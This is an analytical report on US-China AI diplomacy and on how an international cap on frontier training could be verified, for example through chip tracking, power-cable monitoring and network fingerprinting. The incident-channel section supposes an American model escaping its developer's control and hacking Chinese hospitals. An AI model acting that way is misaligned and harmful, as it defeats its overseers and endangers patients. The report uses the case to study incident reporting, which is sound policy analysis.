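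On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements differed slightly. Trump had told the UN that his government would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026), and the White House said that China had accepted the term. The Chinese statement still used "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

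They left larger matters open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). ABC News reported that the summit brought no major breakthrough (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make relations more durable through regular contact between officials.

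Using even an incident channel carries some risk of revealing secrets. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese hospitals' computers. To help China defend itself, American officials might have to explain how the model got in, which would reveal what their best systems can do. If they said nothing, China might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The first serious incident will therefore provide better evidence of both governments' attitudes to secrecy than the announcement of the channel did.

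It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, but if the dialogue lapsed after one meeting, as the Geneva talks did, that would suggest neither side valued it much.

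Abiri also points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such a duty would come closer to a limit than anything the governments have accepted, because a company would have to delay release until it met the requirements.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions without defining them.

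Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If armies took it seriously, however, it might affect competition a great deal, since a drone that waits for a person's approval can lose to one that doesn't. Compliance would also be almost impossible to check from outside, because a weapon that needs approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. A government worried about cheating would normally refuse to give up a real advantage on those terms. The two governments probably accepted them because they did not want machines making such decisions anyway, or because the understanding is too vague to restrict their plans.

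The dialogue, the channel and the promise about military decisions do not limit the development of frontier AI. Both countries may still train models of any size, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The agreements avoid the hard objections to limits because they require no inspections, give no outside body authority, and leave each country's competitive position intact. They are useful evidence that the two governments can talk, but very weak evidence of what either would do if asked to limit development.

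### States without frontier developers

A coalition of about twenty states without frontier AI developers has called for an international body to oversee the technology. These states would give up much less than the leading powers, so their support does not show that they are more public-spirited. A ceiling on the largest training runs would stop almost nothing they are doing, and they would share in any reduction of the danger. An international body would also give them a voice in decisions that Washington, Beijing and a few companies now make without them.

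Inspectors would spend most of their time in other countries' data centres, so these states' support can't show that sovereignty costs are small. Their support is consistent with the view that states dislike foreign authority less when it mainly restrains a stronger state. Unrestrained American or Chinese AI might threaten a small state's independence more than an inspector's visit would.

The coalition's members agree on the need for oversight, but agreeing on who may build which systems is harder, and they might also object to some limits. A ceiling that froze present positions would leave the leaders with systems that nobody else could build. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for a similar reason, and in 1998 its government called the division between states allowed nuclear weapons and states denied them "nuclear apartheid". A country that hopes to have its own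 frontier developer in ten years could make the same complaint about AI.

Some countries without frontier developers are essential to an effective limit. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either country would lose sales, and perhaps protection, if the world bought fewer of them. How these two act in a negotiation would be more informative than a declaration by states with no such sales to lose.

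### How far the public record settles the matter

There is strong evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI. Officials of both parties have said so since 2022, to foreign and domestic audiences, and their actions on chips are consistent with it. There is also good evidence that the United States objects to foreign authority, since it refused to sign a harmless declaration in Paris and asked the G20 to leave AI alone. Nobody knows whether it would still object to limits if it had only one of these motives.

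The table uses invented numbers to show how little an observer can learn from speeches about why a government opposes limits on AI. Suppose the observer considers only two possible main objections, to foreign authority and to losing the government's lead, and thinks them equally likely. The table gives the probability of each kind of behaviour under each motive, and what the observer should believe after seeing that behaviour.

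| Behaviour | Chance if the objection is foreign authority | Chance if the objection is losing the lead | Resulting belief that it is the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces foreign control at the UN | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Cites its rival when asked about a slowdown at home | 30% | 90% | 67% |
| Refuses a two-country cap with no outside body | 20% | 90% | 90% |

The United States has done what the top two rows describe. But almost any leader might mention a rival when asked to slow down alone. If the 30% in the middle row should be 60%, the observer's belief after both statements returns to 50%, and the observer has learned nothing from the speeches. The response to an offer of a two-country cap would be much more informative. With the original numbers, a refusal would raise the belief from 67% to 90%, and an acceptance would lower it to 20%. No American president has had to answer such an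 offer in public.

Trump's doubts about the danger make even this test less reliable for his government. A president who expects the feared events not to happen would refuse the cap whatever he thought about relative gains or sovereignty. Trump has rejected several proposals and suggested few improvements, as someone who doubts the danger would be expected to do. The audits, the incident channel and his remark about minimum guardrails suggest that he does not dismiss every risk, but they concern much smaller dangers than those that would justify a limit.

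China's statements suggest more concern about rank than about inspection, since its officials repeatedly raise equality, exclusive circles and containment. In 2020 Fu came close to saying directly that the obstacle was unequal numbers. But China is behind, so demanding equality is in its interest whatever its deeper motive. Its record on inspection suggests that it weighs what visitors will see against the consequences of refusing them. A proposal for a common ceiling with thorough inspection of Chinese data centres would test both concerns, and Beijing's public statements do not make its response predictable.

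Both sides have said surprisingly little about fear of cheating. In the autumn of 2026, Trump, Bessent and Kratsios talked about leadership and control, Guo and Mao talked about fairness and the UN, and none of them asked for inspections. They had no limit to verify, so the fear may not have come up yet.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. There they could begin the comparison Daley imagines, without negotiating a limit, by widening the incident channel so that each government tells the other before a very large training run begins.

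## What verification engineering can do about cheating and intrusion

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other before every very large training run, each would still want to know whether the other had failed to report one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways to check by how much access they need. Some need little or none, some need the suspected state's permission, and some need rules about the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking the computing a state has declared and searching for computing it has not, and a method that is excellent for one can be useless for the other.

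Verification must be stronger the harder a state would try to evade it. Scher and Thiergart assume a government that may spend billions of dollars on evasion and has skilled engineers with physical access to the chips. They therefore want the checks to make violations far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They also warn that states may be able to do things that companies avoid only to save money. For example, a company may train a model at one site because that is cheaper, but a government could spread the work over many small sites to hide it. Wagman (2026) sets a lower standard in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and costly enough that it isn't worthwhile.

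### Satellites and electricity records

Satellite images can show whether a large data centre exists. They add almost nothing to sovereignty costs because they show the outside of a building, which a rival can photograph without permission.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Such a site needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate rests on one study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates, although a steady load of 10 megawatts might also come from a smelter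 or a cryptocurrency mine.

Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. The table compares the cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose with one of 10²⁷, the highest in the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten examined. Its figures are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100 in training.

| Chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
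|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 790 years |

Satellites would provide much of the verification under the higher ceiling, because a violator would need around 80,000 chips to break it within a year. A single container of chips would be enough to break the lower one. These figures also assume no concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

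### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would be enough to exceed the lower ceiling in three days.

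The simplest form of chip accounting needs no new technology. Each government declares where its chips are, inspectors check that a random sample of them is there, and cameras monitor whether the rest are moved. The UN's scientific advisers stress that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, so inspections are essential. But inspections also show a rival where the chips are and who owns them, which an army may want to keep secret.

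A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server, so the other side learns only its general location. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another chip answer in its place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably not secure enough to prevent this and that better ones were at least two years away.

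### Monitoring a data centre from its cables

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five seconds of readings to classify the chip as training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it.

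They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed small training updates into a stream of normal requests, and the software caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so training took at most about three times as long. A state that found a working disguise would therefore be delayed far less than the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart want.

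*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the method by recording the chip doing permitted work and flagging anything that looked different, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, a data centre with a separate monitor on each of 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour.

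Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor by tampering with the recordings used to set its alarm. He had set the threshold so that 5% of a batch of recordings of permitted work would trigger the alarm. When he added 18 recordings of training to that batch of 340, they made up 5% of the total and raised the threshold to the level of training. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, but it still recognised almost all undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong. A verifier therefore has to control what the chip is doing during the recordings used to set the threshold.

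Power readings can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered models' designs, and even their parameters, from the physical signals chips give off, so a government would be unwise to give a rival the raw readings. A sealed device could analyse the readings on site and send out only an alarm, but both governments would then have to trust the device.

Monitoring the network may get around this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway for all the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must submit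 the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 of these checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The operator can use a splitter in the optical cable to watch the fingerprints leave and confirm that nothing else goes with them. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. The gateway makes it hard to send the results of forbidden training out by cable, but it does not stop the training inside the building, and somebody still has to watch for hidden transmitters and people carrying out disks. Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

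### Proofs about computations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so it could in principle ease the trade-off between transparency and security. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, that each step of a training run followed the declared procedure, or that the training had a specific property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs about training as substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's answers.

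In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the whole training of a large model too computationally demanding to be practical. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. For the operations they tested, generating the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took less than half a second. But a cap limits how much computation goes into a model, which a test score doesn't measure. Even a proof of a complete training run would show only that the operator described that run honestly, not that there were no other runs.

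To rule out other runs, the operator has to account for how the chips' time was used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the main Oxford study of the subject, describes two ways to do this without revealing secrets. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets them run code in a protected area and certify what they ran. The second uses networking equipment like Cankaya's gateway. In both, fingerprints of the work go to a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together. Computers there check the real data and release only the result.

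Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed conditions that would make verification hard: developers could train large models across many small sites, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might cover even that work. They concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expected only limited verification even then.

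The chips themselves are a weak point, because China would need to be sure that an American-designed chip had no hidden functions, and nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices, which can use older and simpler components. The two sides could build these devices together or test each other's, perhaps within several months.

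*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could jointly develop verification tools that both would trust. It was published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and its authors include Chinese and American scholars. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptography under proof, and monitored chips and networks under infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of officials and companies. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can agree on a list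 of options, but not that either government would accept one.

### Inspectors and interviews

Governments could send inspectors now, since visits need permission but little new technology. Visits are less informative than they were for missiles. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a permitted computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a forbidden one. Inspectors can count the chips by walking between the racks, but to learn what the chips are doing, they have to read logs and code or rerun some of the work, which exposes the information a company most wants to protect.

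Unlike the other methods, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers can also uncover undeclared sites. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations on its own. Three rely on people (interviews, whistleblowers and spying) and three on technology (security features in chips, network monitors, and physical sensors such as power meters). Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and threatens the rest.

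### One cap, checked in two ways

Suppose an American company has a declared data centre with 20,000 chips, and a treaty with China bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the rate assumed earlier, such a run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, less than 5% of the site's monthly capacity. If the company could leave 1% of its chip-hours unexplained, it could use the equivalent of 200 chips to finish a forbidden run in about five months.

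Chinese inspectors could count the chips, read the logs, question the staff and choose some jobs to run again. The two governments could instead install gateways and power sensors and have the checks run in a neutral data centre. The table compares what each side would learn.

| | Inspectors on site | Remote proofs |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of compliance** | Logs, repeated jobs and interviews | A verdict on whether sampled jobs match their fingerprints |
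| **What else China learns** | The layout of the site, how the company trains models, and perhaps its code and customers | The number of chips, and how busy the site is and when |
| **What the United States learns** | Which rooms, jobs and people interest the inspectors | Which records China chooses to challenge |
| **Likely forms of cheating** | False logs and coached staff | Tampered equipment and smuggled disks |
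| **Readiness** | Possible now, with permission | Probably several years away |

Remote proofs would greatly reduce what a rival learns, but they would not keep foreigners out entirely, because somebody has to install the equipment, confirm that no cable bypasses it and keep watching the building. The neutral data centre would also be a new outside body, so a government that objects to foreign authority may see little improvement.

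Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent research that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but that research didn't test a whole treaty that a hostile state was trying to exploit. He also stresses the need for fast checks, because a company that used all 20,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 35 hours. A monthly check might find the violation weeks after the company had copied the model.

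Both versions cover only the site the company declared. If the company had a few hundred chips in a warehouse elsewhere, flawless proofs from the main site would give China false confidence. Neither version would reveal a better algorithm that a researcher had worked out on a whiteboard. If the parties lowered the cap to allow for such discoveries, smaller hidden sites would become dangerous. If they banned the research instead, they would need the interviews and code reviews that remote proofs were meant to replace.

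### The campaign to build the tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, calls for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers worry that AI systems will soon do most AI research and that progress will speed up unpredictably. Their signatures suggest that many people in these companies would tolerate some monitoring, though signing did not require them to say how much.

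The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter in August 2026. It found that no verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of verification. It warned that without better tools, governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns.

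IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to pay for prototypes, shared test equipment and eventually a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. The contest would test verification methods against determined opponents, which most existing research has not done, although a team competing for a prize is a much weaker opponent than a state with billions to spend.

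Some of this work has started. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot system for rerunning declared work on a rack of H200 chips. It adds that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat. The team publishes its results even when a method fails.

A gateway that caught most violations while exposing only fingerprints would ease the concerns of governments that fear cheating and of those that fear exposure. But IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead, and no gateway or sensor would make that lead more acceptable to Beijing.

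Even perfect verification would not win over every state in the earlier example of four treaties. If remote checks involved no intrusion and missed no cheating, the secretive state, which valued a freeze with on-site inspections at −8, would value a freeze at 8 and sign. The rivalrous state's value would rise from −5.5 to −2, but it would still refuse because its rival would keep the lead. Negotiators would have to offer it parity or a share of the benefits. Baker and colleagues include benefit sharing among the rules that their methods could help to check, but states would first have to agree to share.

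## Proposed AI agreements compared by the objection they answer

A treaty that froze frontier AI today would lock in two American leads of very different sizes. The lead in models is a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model available for download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the lead in computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

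Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the date and the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better Chinese model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months, but it compares downloadable models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Finke assumed seven months in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) could widen the gap to nine months.

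None of these estimates covers models that companies keep to themselves, so negotiators would not know exactly what they were freezing. Barnett suggests that governments exchange updates on their companies' internal capabilities, along with the locations of major data centres. China would then see the lead it was accepting, which might make it more reluctant to agree.

The gap in computing power is easier to see from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei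 to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by buying, renting or smuggling American chips.

A tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only a few months, partly because followers copy the leader. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. This figure follows from Gan's assumptions about the lead and how long it would take to close, so it illustrates the effect of copying but does not measure it.

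### Who gains from a freeze, a cap or a slowdown

Freezing both countries' models favours the United States, because China would stay a few months behind. Freezing models but not data centres would favour the United States even more, because it can add the most chips and so would be in the strongest position when the freeze ended. Freezing chips too would prevent this, but China would have to accept about a tenth of American computing power for as long as the treaty lasted.

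A common cap on training runs favours China but does not make the two countries equal. With ten times as many chips, the United States could carry out ten capped runs for every Chinese one and test many more ideas. If the cap were above the present American level, the United States would reach it first and then wait while China caught up.

A proportional slowdown, in which both countries halve their research, may help the follower even though it looks neutral. At first China would be twice as many months behind, because it would take twice as long to cross the same gap. But halving research does not slow copying. In Gan's simplest formula, the gap in capability settles at (ν − a)/δ, where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If ν and a are both halved and δ stays the same, the gap halves too.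 China would end up as many months behind as before, but each month would represent half as much progress. The United States could prevent this by making its methods harder to copy.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of benefit sharing. A leading state can share what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and training methods. It can also share access to finished systems, or money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

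Some advocates of benefit sharing want faster growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to help shape the technology instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Leading states may want allies, customers or signatures on a safety agreement, and they can make access to the technology conditional on following safety rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use weaker states' dependence on that access to coerce them.

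Sharing influence over AI is usually called power sharing. It could mean giving others a vote on when anyone may train a more capable model, a joint key needed to run a data centre, or the means to build equivalent systems. Sharing chips and training methods therefore provides both a benefit and a source of power, whereas sharing profits mostly provides a benefit.

Suppose the United States paid China $100 billion a year from AI profits but kept sole control of the best models. China would be richer but would still trail the United States in AI. If China feared that Washington would use those models to coerce it, the payments would not remove that danger, and Washington could stop them during any dispute.

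A joint key would reassure China more, because China could stop the data centre even if relations broke down. But the United States would then need Chinese consent to run a data centre on its own soil, which is a severe sovereignty cost. Money may satisfy a state holding out for better terms, but a state that fears coercion will probably want some power, and giving it power gives the other side a reason to object.

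Sharing safety methods may be easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every country has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Better safety methods make a rival's systems less dangerous to everyone, although they may also help the rival build more capable ones.

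### The ozone fund as a precedent

The Multilateral Fund of the ozone treaty shows that compensation can bring reluctant states into an agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of which were cheap refrigerants. China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay to replace these chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create the fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

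The fund gave developing countries a say in decisions as well as money. Industrialised and developing countries each have seven seats on its executive committee, and when the committee votes, a decision needs a majority in each group. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which was another reason to join.

The comparison between the ozone treaty and limits on frontier AI fails in several ways. Accountants can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but nobody can say what a country would lose by not building a more capable AI system. The ozone treaty also created a market in substitutes for American companies, and a limit on frontier AI would create no obvious equivalent. Finally, governments may fear that a rival with more capable AI could disarm them, a fear they never had about better refrigerants.

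The payments might also have to go the other way. Under a common cap, the United States would give up more than China, so China would have to compensate the richer country, perhaps with trade concessions. The fund is a better precedent for countries outside the race, such as India, which would give up a chance to develop frontier AI later. Access to existing systems could plausibly make up for some of that.

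### A halt that gives up the lead

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the largest American concession of the five proposals considered here. Its bans on large training runs and related research could last for decades. Besides the loss of the American lead, Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and losses for industry and investors among its drawbacks.

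An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The usual objection to foreign authority would apply much less to these two leading powers, because they would hold the authority themselves. Other countries would have less say, although the draft aims for every country to join and allows sanctions on those that refuse. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the two powers alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

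The agreement would burden states that have secrets to protect. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to replace the inspectors, and both powers could use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether states would accept the monitoring such a ban requires, and suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that other industries take strict precautions against much smaller risks. This argument will not persuade a government that thinks the chance is near zero.

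The draft treaty would also treat the United States and China less equally than it appears to. It would let people keep using existing AI, so American companies could keep running models that the treaty would stop Chinese companies from matching. The United States would therefore keep some of its current lead, though it would give up the chance to extend it.

### Institutions modelled on nuclear ones

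*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from the rules governments apply to their own companies. Developers would have to report very large training runs in advance and might later need approval for them. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold for such rules was 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regulatory systems and promote research, access and benefit sharing.

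A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to take part, because only countries whose rules satisfied its agency could import the most advanced chips. A registry would identify each chip, and inspectors would conduct random audits. Data centres could send auditors anonymised reports showing whether chips were in use but not what they were computing. National regulators would handle much of the oversight, so sovereignty costs would be lower than under a foreign inspectorate.

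Neither institution would set a ceiling, so a country with more chips would stay ahead. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier systems together, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of that project. China could reasonably see the whole plan as a way to regulate its imports while its rivals moved ahead, much as India saw the nuclear treaty.

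Belfield answers doubts about the strength of the incentive by arguing that chip supply is unusually concentrated. Many production steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. China would also get a regular way to obtain chips by complying with rules, which present export controls do not offer. This incentive will weaken if Huawei catches up, and Belfield accepts that the scheme would make less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

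### A time limit and a way out

Finke pays the most attention to sovereignty. Parties to the proposed agreement would cap training for a fixed period and set up an organisation at the start to work out when development could safely continue. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

He chose a four-month notice period because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. The period would be shorter than about 70% of those in a study of 86 international agreements, and much shorter than the two years' notice Japan had to give under the Washington Naval Treaty.

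Finke's first priority for the conditions for raising the cap is an accurate assessment of the danger, followed by sovereignty and then ease of verification. He reasons that a great power that nobody can force to comply is likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Critics could object that an easy exit makes the agreement fragile, and Finke notes that developers could spend a fixed period preparing to speed up when it ended. He suggests that a fixed limit might still serve as a stopgap while the parties work out better conditions.

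The proposal does not compensate a party that gains less than another. If the cap rose in steps, the United States could use its extra chips to reach each new level first. A right to leave would give China some protection against being kept in second place, but leaving would return it to a race against a country with ten times its computing power.

### Export controls as a threat or a fixture

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) address China's fear of falling behind. They expect China to refuse any pacing deal that makes it permanently second, and want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI unless China agrees to a mutual pacing deal. Export controls on chips are the most obvious way to do this. A year and a half earlier, their *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) had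 argued that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational American response.

A threat makes having no deal worse for China without changing what it gains from a deal. Suppose China values a deal at −2 and no deal at 0, so it refuses. If throttling would lower the value of no deal to −5, China would do better to sign. But it would have a reason to leave the deal once it no longer needed American chips.

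Some evidence suggests that the threat would be effective. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A Tencent executive made a similar complaint about computing resources in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement could increase the American advantage in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the advantage would be 17-fold if China's own chip production grew slowly, but only fivefold if it grew quickly. The threat is therefore probably more valuable now than it will be later.

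Critics of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, argue that such controls push China towards self-reliance. A threat could also confirm Beijing's belief that the United States wants to contain it. This criticism applies less to Goldstein and Salib's approach if Washington really would relax the pressure in return for a deal. But allies and companies may be less willing to enforce the controls if they expect Washington to bargain them away.

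Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". In his earlier essay, he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the essay's section on China, where Amodei writes that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states. To protect that lead, he would refuse to sell China chips or the machines that make them, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and improve security at AI companies. His first check is to have outside evaluators work inside each company.

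How much time the lead would provide is uncertain. Gan shows that a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead in months, because the follower runs out of new ideas to copy. He assumes that a leader with a six-month lead would stay ahead for 12 months. If the lead were three months and copying closed the same share of the gap each month, his formula would give just under four months. An American slowdown could therefore last a few months or more than a year, depending on whether Raschka's estimate or Finke's is right.

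Shultz objects that Amodei is inflaming tensions with the country whose cooperation matters most, and implying without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. He also considers distillation more a commercial problem than a national security threat. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from restrictions on them. Amodei answers that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain military dominance. His plan is also more practical in that the United States could start it without Chinese consent.

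Amodei's plan, however, offers China little, because Beijing would accept pacing and get no relief from export controls. Washington would have to choose between keeping the controls fixed, as Amodei proposes, and trading them for a deal, as Goldstein and Salib propose.

### Which objections the proposals answer

| Proposal | Fear of unequal gains | Sovereignty costs | Fear of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
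| Scher and colleagues | Mostly answers China's, through equal limits on new models; asks the United States to give up its lead | High exposure; the two leading powers keep authority over the rules | Main purpose of the checks |
| Belfield | Offers chips but leaves the ranking alone | Moderate, since national regulators do much of the work | Partly, through chip registries and audits |
| Finke | Hardly addresses it | Reduces them with a time limit and a right to leave | Leaves it to other verification proposals |
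| Goldstein and Salib | Rules out permanent second place for China | Does little to reduce them | Could deter violations if the United States can resume throttling |
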